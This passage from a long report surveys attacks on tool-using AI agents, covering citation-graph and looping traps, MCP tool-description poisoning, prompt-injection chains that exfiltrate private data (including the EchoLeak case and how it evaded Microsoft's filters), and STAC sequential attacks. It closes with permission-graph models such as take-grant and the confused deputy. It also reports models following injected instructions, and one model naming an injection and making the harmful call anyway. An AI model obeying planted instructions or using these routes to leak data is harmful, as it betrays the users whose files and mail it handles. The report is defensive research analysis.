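The paper describes this as wasting 75% of the budget, but three visits are only 30% of the ten tool calls the agent was allowed.

### What about 11,000 runs found

The navigation tests used a frozen copy of a real citation graph, with 9,878 papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. Google's Gemini 2.5 models wrote the fake papers, and none of the tested agents ran on Gemini, so no agent had to judge its own model's writing. The cycles were 2, 3 or 5 hops long. The fakes had three levels of plausibility, from papers in leading venues to papers with obvious anomalies in venues that don't exist.

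The first five models in the table are from the main tests. The last five are newer models from a smaller repeat, with about 100 scenarios each. Drift rates are for tests in which five of the ten passages were misleading.

| Model | Drift rate | Entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
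| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Llama-3 hardly used its tools, so Zhan and colleagues sensibly treat it as untested rather than robust, even though it looks almost immune to traps. It both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those.

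Tool use may also explain why Claude appears to have got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet entered traps in 25% of all runs, but in 51% of the runs where it opened a paper and followed a reference, which is close to the newer model's 58%. Leaving out Llama-3, the newer models were better on average than the older ones at rejecting false claims (drift fell from 59% to 43%) but no better at avoiding fake papers (entry stayed at 73%).

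Agents that entered a trap usually wasted few calls, though. In the main tests, they made an average of 3.8 retrieval calls, of which 2.0 went to fake papers. The paper's abstract mentions infinite loops, but agents returned to fake papers more than once in only 0.9% of runs. Average waste was nearly the same for all three cycle lengths, at 54% to 56%. The researchers conclude that traps work equally well whatever their length. A simpler explanation is that most agents stopped before the length could matter, since two visits aren't enough to go round even the shortest cycle.

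Many entries into traps may not have involved following a link. In more than half of the runs where GPT-4o entered a trap, it opened no paper or followed no reference. It may often have just opened a fake paper from the search results. That is still a weakness, but it is closer to trusting a bad source than to being misled by false links.

### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Zhan and colleagues argue that an agent's resistance to false claims is almost no assurance that it will resist traps. Their main statistical evidence is a transfer test. They trained a simple classifier to predict which belief attacks would succeed and tested it on navigation attacks, then did the reverse. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.55 from belief to navigation and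 0.58 from navigation to belief.

Both scores are near chance, but the 95% interval for the second is 0.53 to 0.62, which excludes chance, so there may be a weak connection. The test also measures whether the clues that predict one attack's success predict the other's. These clues were very different, such as hedged wording for one attack and the number of tool calls for the other. A classifier could therefore fail to transfer even if the same models were robust to both attacks.

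The two measures don't look independent across models either. Setting Llama-3 aside, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate on both measures in the main tests and Qwen2.5 had the highest. Among the newer models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the two lowest rates on both. Four or five models per group are too few to establish a correlation, but these results don't support the abstract's claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other.

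Good resistance to false claims doesn't seem to be enough to protect an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest drift rate of all ten models and still opened fake papers in most runs. This result comes only from literature review, where an agent is supposed to browse, whereas an agent looking up a payment account may need only a link or two. *AgentLSD* (2026) takes a related approach in security tasks, using decoys that carry no instructions to test which path an agent explores.

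### A trap made of true reports

The POTEMKIN results only partly show whether a trap can work without a false belief. DeepSeek-V3 kept following fake references even after noting that it couldn't find the papers it expected, which suggests that doubt alone doesn't stop an agent. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 cited fake surveys as authorities in their final answers, so they did believe something false. Plausibility also mattered, as agents entered 55% of the traps with the most convincing papers and 26% of those with the least convincing.

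*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case. The attacker, a customer of an online business service, submits a tool that reports whether the staff directory has finished synchronising. The customer then asks the agent to do an ordinary task and confirm synchronisation before stopping. The tool's reports are all accurate, but synchronisation never finishes because the directory keeps changing.

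When the directory had stopped changing, an agent running Qwen3.8-27B needed five tool calls to create a channel and post a message. When updates continued, it made 40 calls under a limit of 40 turns and 200 under a limit of 200. It completed the original task each time and believed nothing false about the directory. The attacker needs more access than in POTEMKIN because they must supply both a tool and part of the request. The researchers simulated the updates.

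Other attacks inject text that interferes more openly with an agent's judgment of whether it has finished. *LoopTrap* (2026) reports that such text made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average.

### Keeping a record of visited nodes

Zhan and colleagues tested two general defences, a filter for odd-looking text and a prompt telling the agent to scrutinise tool results. Each cut the success rate of navigation attacks from 48.5% to zero. But the share of clean tasks that agents completed fell from 83% to 48% with the filter and to 54% with the prompt. At its default setting, the filter flagged everything, genuine or fake, giving it a false-alarm rate of 100%.

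A record of visited nodes is aimed more directly at cycles. The software around the agent saves the identifier of each node and stops the agent from going back to one. In a cycle of ℓ nodes, the agent wastes ℓ visits before the first repeat. Suppose each visit costs one step, the agent has B steps, and the honest work needs m of them. The trap still prevents the agent from finishing if

ℓ > B − m

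If the agent has ten steps and its task needs six, the record protects it from a cycle of three nodes, but a cycle of five would leave it one step short. The record doesn't protect against a long chain of new nodes, because no node appears to repeat. An attacker who controls the tool can build such a chain by inventing another holding company each time the assistant asks who owns the last one, or by giving an old company a new identifier.

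It also matters whether software enforces the record or the model only sees it. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeat themselves even with no attacker present. It defines a loop as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. When software summarised the agent's history to save space, Qwen3-8B looped in 57% of tasks. Adding an explicit record of past actions to the summary left the rate between 52% and 63%.

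Software that refused exact repeats cut the rate only to 47%, and the average number of steps barely changed, from 15.0 to 14.7. The model kept proposing calls it had already made. Training it on its own loops cut the rate to 6% and the average to 4.7 steps, with about the same task success. But a repeated call that returns something new doesn't count as a loop under this definition, so both the software and the training could fail to stop a trap like the unfinished directory.

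### Detecting cycles

A cycle detector looks for patterns across several steps. The agent platform OpenHands uses one simple rule that flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. By itself, this rule would miss a cycle of two nodes, because the agent alternates between them.

In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested more flexible methods on 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant, 57 of which contained an unproductive cycle. A method that looked for repeated sequences of operations caught 88% of the runs with cycles, but only 30% of its alarms were correct, because looking up ten different companies has the same structure as looking up one company ten times. When the method also checked for similar outputs, 62% of its alarms were correct and it still caught 86% of the runs with cycles.

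These results come from the best settings for that set of runs, with no attacker. An attacker could vary the wording of each fake node so that its output looked like progress. Fake papers on different aspects of a topic would naturally vary in this way.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models made the same call three or more times in a row in 12.4% and 28.9% of samples, apparently because of ordinary failures.

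### Limiting steps and cost

A step limit stops an agent after a set number of steps, whether or not a trap has been detected, so making the trap longer or changing it won't get round the limit. Many agent systems have a step limit. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) lists the limits in three such systems as 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps.

The limit has to cover the whole loop. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 public agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 of them. Some developers had left the limit out. A limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, a cap on one agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from starting that agent repeatedly.

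Even a well-placed limit reduces the damage from an attack without preventing it. Lowering the limit means an attack can waste fewer steps, but it also makes it easier for a trap to use up the steps that the real task needs. Ana's company could instead set aside a fixed number of steps for the ownership search, and have the assistant tell her if it hasn't found the owner within that number.

Traps that keep changing may require a fixed stopping condition. When Yu and colleagues had the tool check only the first version of the directory it read, the agent stopped normally after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still pending.

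Steps can also differ enormously in how many tokens they use. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server that prompts the agent to call the same tool repeatedly. Each call includes a long list and a new segment number, so the calls don't repeat exactly. The server shows apparent progress after each call and returns the real result only at the end. The final answers were nearly always as good as before, but in the worst case the model's output for a query grew from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as much. A limit of 25 steps would still allow much of that output, so the software also needs a limit on total tokens or spending.

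## How do individually safe tools combine into a harmful sequence?

An agent can leak a private contract in three tool calls, too few to trigger a step limit. Ana's company may have reviewed and approved all three tools.

### What a review of one tool can't see

A reviewer who looks at one tool asks what it can read, what it can change and who may use it. Fifteen tools need 15 such reviews, but they form 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs and 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ordered triples of distinct tools. A sixteenth tool adds one review, 30 pairs and 630 triples.

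Most of these combinations are harmless, or the tools in them can't exchange anything useful. A tool that accepts only an amount of money can't take the text of a contract, but one with a free-text field, such as the body of an email, can take the output of almost any other tool. The model can copy a result from its context into a later call, so the two tools don't need a direct connection.

Three of the purchasing assistant's five tools are enough for a leak.

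| Role | Tool | Why it looks safe alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source of untrusted text | read_inbox | It only reads, and Ana needs her mail |
| Sensitive data | read_contract | It only reads, and Ana may see the contracts |
| Exit | send_email | It holds no secrets of its own |

Suppose a stranger sends Ana an email with hidden instructions, and Ana asks the assistant to handle the morning's email. The assistant reads the message, opens the contract with Supplier A and emails its terms to the stranger. Ana is allowed to do each of these things, so every permission check passes.

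The call that sends data out has to come last, but the other two calls can come in either order. If the assistant opened the contract earlier to check the price on an invoice, the text is already in its context when the stranger's message arrives. A rule against opening contracts after reading outside mail would not block this sequence.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination of private data, malicious content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". In *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, a talk for security practitioners, Schneider advises that no agent session should hold all three, although any two can be justified. This rule is quick to check, but an ordinary office assistant breaks it. Applying it also depends on someone recognising every route by which data can leave. For example, another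 company runs look_up_supplier, so whatever the assistant enters as a supplier's name also leaves Ana's company.

### Changing the tools the agent can see

To produce a harmful sequence, an attacker can alter the tool graph, usually by providing a tool, or steer the agent through legitimate tools without changing any of them.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to alter the graph. In tool-description poisoning, the provider hides instructions in a tool's description, which can create a false link between tools. For example, the description of a supplier lookup might present reading the contract as a required first step, and the model would then connect two tools that don't need to be used together.

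A look-alike tool has the same name as a trusted one, so the client may call the wrong one. In a "rug pull", an attacker offers a useful tool that does what it claims, then changes it once people rely on it. Wang and colleagues cite a case disclosed by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a fact-of-the-day tool was modified to send a user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's phone number.

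An attacker can also manipulate which tool the model selects. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025), padding a tool's description with keywords can drastically change its ranking. ToolHijacker, an attack described in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), optimises the wording of tool documentation.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions. A company can pin them itself by saving each description when it approves the tool and blocking the tool if the text changes. This check misses changes to the tool's code that leave the description the same.

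Some newer attacks are designed so that no single tool description or call reveals them. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions ShareLock, which spreads an attack across several tool descriptions, and MCP-ITP, in which a poisoned tool steers the model towards a legitimate, high-privilege tool. The agent never has to call the poisoned tool, so a log of the tools it used would list only legitimate ones.

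### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (2025), an early benchmark, put a poisoned tool beside a server's legitimate ones and recorded which calls the model chose. According to *Weighing the Envelope*, it contains 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers and 353 real tools. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, but choosing a call doesn't prove that it would have run or done any harm.

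In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked an isolated test system for actual effects of attacks, such as altered files. Across 32 cases and eight models, the average attack success rate ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to nearly 100% for GPT-4o. Altering a trusted tool succeeded more often (95.2%) than adding a new malicious one (82.8%). A safety filter lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 84.4% and didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's at all.

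The decimals in that study should be read with some caution. Several of the published rates are 99.8%, but each model had 160 runs, so a single failure would lower a perfect score to 99.4%.

The most recent large test produced a much wider range of success rates. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested combinations of 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. They report that the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time, with rates of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

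They also graded the evidence for each of the 2,113 successes. In 64.9% of them, the agent had called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, it had contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, a planted secret had reached that server. Counting only these confirmed leaks, about 256 in 9,720 combinations, would give a success rate below 3%, far lower than counting calls would.

*MCPTox* and Liu and colleagues both found that more capable models were often easier to exploit because they followed the poisoned instructions more faithfully. Shaikh and Montaruli's results suggest that this no longer holds in general. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the stronger models they tested, failed in only 8 of 530 combinations and explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. But Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the prompt injection in words and then made the harmful call anyway.

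The frameworks made less difference. In nine of them, attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time, and none contained a deliberate defence against tool poisoning. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, partly because it doesn't allow two tools to have the same name. A scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

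An attack from a malicious server may succeed more often when the agent is also connected to honest servers. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports a success rate of 47.8% when the compromised server was the only one connected and 78.3% when four others were connected as well. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation cut the rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%.

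### Steering an agent through legitimate tools

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls none of the tools. The attacker can put text where the victim's agent will later read it, such as in a forum post or a shared document, and has an inbox or web server to receive stolen data. The attacker can't break into the agent, the model or any MCP server, and doesn't need to know which files the victim has.

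The attack has three phases:

1. Parasitic ingestion: the agent reads the planted instructions while doing a legitimate task.
2. Privacy collection: the instructions lead it to open private files or messages with another tool.
3. Privacy disclosure: it sends what it found to the attacker with a third tool.

These phases match the source, sensitive data and exit in Ana's case. The first phase is ordinary prompt injection, but the damage depends on which other tools are available. A web reader alone can't open Ana's contracts, whatever an attacker writes on a page.

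Zhao and colleagues identify two root causes. The first is that context and tools are not isolated from each other, so outside text can influence later tool calls. The second is that nothing enforces least privilege, so an agent that started by searching a forum can go on to read local files and send email. They blame MCP's design rather than the models, though their tests found large differences between models.

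### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools to find out how common the necessary tools are. They included only servers packaged for direct installation, so the sample doesn't represent every server in use.

GPT-4o first read each tool's description and input format and assigned the tool any of the three roles that applied. Three reviewers checked these role assignments and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky.

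The researchers then tested each flagged tool in a real AI application, the code editor Cursor. Where possible, they planted fake secrets or controlled web content so they could recognise a successful read or transfer. They used a model to examine the logs, and three reviewers checked its conclusions. This confirmed at least one of the three roles for 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total), which came from 370 servers (27.2%).

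| Role | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Reads text from outside | 487 |
| Reads private data | 406 |
| Sends data out | 190 |

Some tools appear in more than one row, but only two tools have all three roles, and only two of the 1,360 servers cover all three. A reviewer who checked servers one at a time would therefore find a complete chain on only those two servers. But anyone who installed a web reader, a file reader and an email tool from three separate servers would also have a complete chain.

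The paper calls the confirmed tools exploitable, but most of them have no defect. For example, a web reader is supposed to read web pages, including pages written by attackers. The figure of 1,062 may be too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts or tokens that the researchers couldn't easily get, and others wouldn't run reliably. Failing the second stage is therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe.

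### From a capability to a successful attack

Zhao and colleagues next built ten chains, favouring popular servers. For nine of them, they paired tools at random across servers, and for the tenth they took all three tools from a Microsoft 365 server. They tested each chain ten times in Cursor. The table shows five of the chains.

| Reads outside text | Reads private data | Sends it out | Successes in ten trials |
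|---|---|---|---|
| Web reader | Local files | Gmail | 8 |
| Browser | Desktop tool settings | Notion page | 7 |
| Web request tool | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | Microsoft 365 mail | 3 |
| Web scraper | Project board | Name of a music collection | 0 |

The other five chains each worked in one to four trials. Nine of the ten chains succeeded at least once, which is the paper's headline result, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The planted text reached the model in every trial, so the 64 failures happened later.

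The researchers suggest that a chain works better when its tools are related, since it would be odd for a model to save, for instance, a work plan as the name of a music collection. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results of only ten chains.

The model made a bigger difference. They tested the chain of web reader, local files and Gmail with three wordings of the planted text, several clients and seven model settings. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted in all 75 of their trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. GPT-4.1 leaked the data in 12 of 75, nine of them in one client, Codex, so the client mattered too.

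These are 2025 models, and the wording of the three texts was fixed in advance. Perfect resistance to them is encouraging, but an attacker who rewrote the text after each refusal might have found a version that worked.

The trials also started with much of the attack already set up. The test user asked the agent to open the attacker's page, all three tools were connected, and the client ran calls without asking for approval. In Ana's company, the attacker would first need her assistant to have all three tools and to read the planted text. Ana might also notice a request to approve an email to a stranger. Many users would not see such a request, though. Zhao and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which about 20% of new users, and over 40% of experienced ones, approve all actions automatically.

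The census counts parts an attacker could use, and the trials estimate what happens once those parts and the attacker's text are in place. Neither measures the share of real agents that an outsider could steal from.

### When every request looks harmless

A sequence can be dangerous without involving an outsider or a leak. *STAC*, short for sequential tool attack chaining (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), studies an attacker who talks to the agent directly, perhaps through a stolen account.

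In one example, an attacker asks the agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a copy exists, and then to delete all compressed files to save space. Each request is routine office housekeeping, but the third destroys the document because the first two left only the compressed copy.

The researchers automated the design of such attacks. A language model planned a chain of two to six tool calls that looked harmless until the last one. A second model ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed. Another wrote ordinary-looking requests that would lead the agent to make the early calls. The attacker then had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the final call.

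Across 483 cases and eight models, the agents made the final tool call 91.2% of the time on average. But they hadn't carried out the early steps themselves, and instead received an invented conversation in which those steps had already happened. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history using a stolen account or software that accepts old message logs. GPT-4.1 planned the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, without human validation.

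The sequence accounts for only part of the attack's success. On 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, but asking the agent for the same final goal in a single request also succeeded 72.8% of the time.

The attacker in the simulations also knew all the tools and data in advance. Li and colleagues ran a second test on real MCP tools for files and web browsing, where the attacker saw only the tool descriptions and had to discover the rest. GPT-4.1 carried out 35.5% of the attacks when the attacker had prepared a chain, and 12.5% when the attacker improvised. This test used only 32 tasks, but it is probably the better guide to an outsider's chances of success.

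Asking the agent to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation lowered GPT-4.1's rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it was back up to 86.7%. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments had a more lasting effect, with a final rate of 78.1%. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step attacks, has since adopted the same method and added automatic rewriting of requests when an attack stalls.

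### EchoLeak: an exit that nobody listed as a tool

Researchers at the security company Aim Labs found a chain of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. They named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts but does not reproduce it.

The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions disguised as ordinary business text. The employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and writes a reply that includes an image whose web address contains confidential data from that material. The employee's application automatically tries to load the image, and the request sends the data to the attacker.

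Microsoft had defences at several points, and the attack got past each one. The email's wording avoided a prompt injection filter. The link used a format that another filter didn't remove. The application loaded images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from other sites on request, so the attack sent the data out through that service.

The email was the source, the employee's files held the sensitive data, and the exit was a feature for displaying pictures. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so a reviewer who looked only for tools that send messages would have found no way for the data to leave.

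Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. It said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format used in the attack from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications in some contexts.

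These changes address the known route, but Copilot still has to combine outside mail with internal files to do much of its job. Its safety therefore depends heavily on finding every way sensitive data can leave. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

### Reviewing combinations

A company can start by recording each tool's roles at installation. Suppose four of its fifteen tools read outside text, five read private data and three send data out, with no tool in two groups. Then 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations of three tools cover all three roles, far fewer than the 2,730 possible ordered sequences of three different tools. People could review 60 combinations by hand, and software can search larger sets.

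Such a list would have missed the image in EchoLeak and the document deletion in STAC, which requires neither private data nor an exit. Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, also found that static information about tools couldn't establish whether data from one tool had reached another, so they needed a record of the actual calls and their contents. In their 2,579 test runs, attacks that combined several cues didn't always do better than simple ones, perhaps because each extra step can fail.

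Zhao and colleagues recommend auditing sequences of tool calls and asking for confirmation at risky transitions, such as from reading a web page to opening a local file. They didn't test these measures. Labels that follow data from one call to the next could make these checks more precise.

Narrowing one tool may be simpler. Ana's assistant uses send_email only to confirm payments to her, so the company could replace it with a tool that sends only to Ana's address. She would still get the confirmations, but the assistant could no longer email the contract to an outsider, even if it followed the stranger's instructions. The company would have to give up that protection if it later wanted the assistant to answer suppliers.

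## How can an attacker gain authority through a chain of permissions?

Narrowing a tool limits what an attacker can do with the authority Ana's assistant already has. The attacker can also try to get more authority or borrow someone else's. This usually takes several links in the permission graph, because few systems store a separate permission for every person and every resource.

### A permission check looks for a path

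When the assistant tries to pay Supplier A, the payment system looks for a path from Ana to the right to make payments. Security engineers call this relationship-based access control. Google built such a system, Zanzibar, for services such as Drive, YouTube and Calendar. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) explains how it works.

Zanzibar stores permissions as relation tuples, in the form object#relation@user. Two tuples would cover Ana:

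group:finance#member@ana

payments:suppliers#payer@group:finance#member

These mean that Ana is a member of Finance and that every member of Finance may pay suppliers. Because the user in a tuple can be a whole group, groups can contain other groups. For a user U and a permission o#r, the basic check is

CHECK(U, o#r) = there is a tuple o#r@U, or there is a tuple o#r@U′ where U′ is a group and CHECK(U, U′) is true

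The second half repeats the check at the next link, through as many nested groups as needed. Pang and colleagues describe group membership as a question of whether one node can reach another.

Some links in a permission graph exist only because of a rule. For example, an application can make every editor of a document a viewer too, or give a document the same viewers as its folder. Zanzibar's ordinary read request returns only the stored tuples, so an auditor who uses it to list a document's viewers might not see the document's owner. A separate request finds everyone who has access.

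One link can also affect many people. Putting one group inside another is a small edit that may give every account in the inner group the outer group's access. Zanzibar keeps an index of nested groups for some applications, and adding or deleting a single tuple can cause tens of thousands of updates to that index.

Zanzibar held more than two trillion tuples when Google described it. Its design has spread beyond Google, and OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, last updated in August 2026, describes an open-source system based on it.

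### Checking against old permissions

Zanzibar keeps copies of its data around the world, and a recent change may not have reached the copy that answers a request. Pang and colleagues call this danger the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If the system checks Bob against the old list, he can read the new material.

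Always checking the latest permissions would mean waiting for distant data centres to agree. Instead, Zanzibar issues a timestamped token, called a zookie, when someone saves new content. The application stores the zookie with the content, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as the zookie. Bob might still see the old version briefly, but not what Charlie added.

Zanzibar is stricter about requests to change content, which it checks against the latest permissions. A payment system should do the same, because otherwise someone removed from Finance a minute ago might still be able to send money.

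These measures only help after someone has removed the permission. If a contractor left in March and nobody removed their account from Finance, even an up-to-date check will approve their payments.

### Can anyone predict where a permission will lead?

A check covers the permissions that exist now. Before giving Ben a new right, the company would also want to know whether he could pass it on or use it to get other rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

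Their model stores permissions in a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a user or program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands change the table. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, this command lets a file's owner share it:

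if own is in (owner, file), then enter read into (friend, file)

A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Leaks are often intentional, as when an owner shares a file, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing the people you trust from the table before checking whether it is safe. The result then depends only on what everyone else could do.

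The proof shows that a permission system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the machine's memory tape. Each subject's rights over itself record what is on its part of the tape, and the commands copy the machine's moves. A particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can decide safety for every permission system.

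The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can decide safety, although Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the 1976 proof of how hard this case is to decide. If commands can't create new subjects or objects, safety is also decidable, but the computation probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

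The multi-step attacks described earlier raise the same difficulty, because each edit can make others possible. No program can take any set of approval rules and always work out whether Company B could end up being paid, but Ana's company can choose rules that are simple enough to analyse.

### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model to find out what becomes possible with a small, fixed set of rules. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* that even simple-looking protection rules may interact in extremely complex ways. In the version in Snyder (1980), *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, permissions form a graph whose links are labeled with rights, including two special rights, t (take) and g (grant).

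| Rule | Links that must exist | Link that x can add |
|---|---|---|
| Take | x has t over y, and y has right α over z | x has α over z |
| Grant | x has g over y, and x has right α over z | y has α over z |

In both rules, x must be a subject, meaning a node that can act. A subject can also create a new node and give itself any rights over it, and can remove rights from its own links.

Suppose a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, updates Ana's supplier records every night. The assistant can use the service account's credentials, and it can share access with Ben in Marketing. If w is the right to change the records, the graph starts with three links:

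- assistant has t over service account
- service account has w over supplier records
- assistant has g over Ben

Two steps are then enough to let Ben change Supplier A's account number:

1. The assistant takes w over the supplier records from the service account.
2. The assistant grants w over the supplier records to Ben.

Someone reviewing the three original links one at a time would find none that directly connects Ben to the supplier records. Snyder would call this theft, because Ben gets the right without any original holder granting it. The service account held the right at the start but did nothing. Deleting any one of the three links would prevent the theft.

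The service account is passive here, but an original holder can also take part in a theft without granting the stolen right. Snyder's definition allows for this because someone could trick the holder into helping.

Software can check for such possibilities in time proportional to the size of the graph. When every node is a subject, a person can obtain a right over a resource if a chain of take or grant links connects them to a node that already has that right. If several nodes each hold part of what the person wants, a chain must connect the person to each of those nodes.

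Rights can pass in either direction along these links. Suppose the assistant can grant rights to the service account but can't take rights from it. The assistant creates a mailbox with both t and g over it, then grants the service account g over the mailbox. If the service account cooperates, which it must this time, it grants the mailbox w over the supplier records, and the assistant takes w from the mailbox.

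The test assumes that everyone will cooperate, which is pessimistic for honest employees but sensible for an agent that might follow instructions hidden in an email. Snyder also worked out the smallest number of subjects that have to act for a right to spread. In Ben's original route, only the assistant has to act.

The take and grant rules cover the transfer of rights, but people can also get information they have no right to read. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) calls this de facto transfer, as opposed to de jure transfer, in which someone gains the right itself. If the assistant reads a contract and tells Ben the price, Ben learns it even though the permission graph correctly shows that he can't open the contract. The paper adds four rules to the model to cover de facto transfer.

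### Four ways to abuse a permission graph

An attacker can exploit permissions in four different ways, and may use several together.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in Ana's company |
|---|---|---|
| False link | Gets someone to add a permission that shouldn't exist | Company B becomes an approved payee on the strength of a misleading application |
| Unintended path | Uses genuine permissions that have an unexpected combined effect | Ben reaches the supplier records through the assistant and the service account |
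| Stale link | Uses access that should have ended | A former contractor's account can still make payments |
| Misused authority | Gets an agent to use its proper permissions for the wrong purpose | A stranger's email leads the assistant to send out a contract |

Stricter approval of new permissions may stop a false link, but it doesn't affect paths that already exist. Expiry dates deal with stale links. An attacker can mislead an agent even when the permission graph is accurate and up to date, and in that case cleaning up the graph won't help unless the agent had more access than it needed.

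Large organisations can create unintended paths without noticing. *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) describes an automated account in a company's development environment that has no direct access to production, the systems that customers use. The account can modify a program that runs with greater permissions. Those permissions give access to a deployment role in another account, which can reach production. Kohler works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such paths, and presents the case as a representative scenario rather than a real incident.

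Agents may also make old permission mistakes easier to exploit, because they can search everything their user can open. Neo4j's *Architecting Trusted Agents*, based on a talk by Alex Babeanu of the identity company IndyKite, cites a Concentric AI report. The report found that 57% of the records that organisations shared with all their staff contained sensitive information, and that Microsoft Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation on average. These figures measure exposure rather than theft, and many of the people using Copilot may have had good reasons to see the records.

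### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there.

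The same directory held the company's billing file. A customer named that file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's, so the compiler overwrote the billing information.

The compiler had two sources of authority, the customer's and its own, and had no way to choose which one applied to a particular file. Hardy points out that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe later, when the company gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory.

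The company first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, so they could not have directed the debugging output there.

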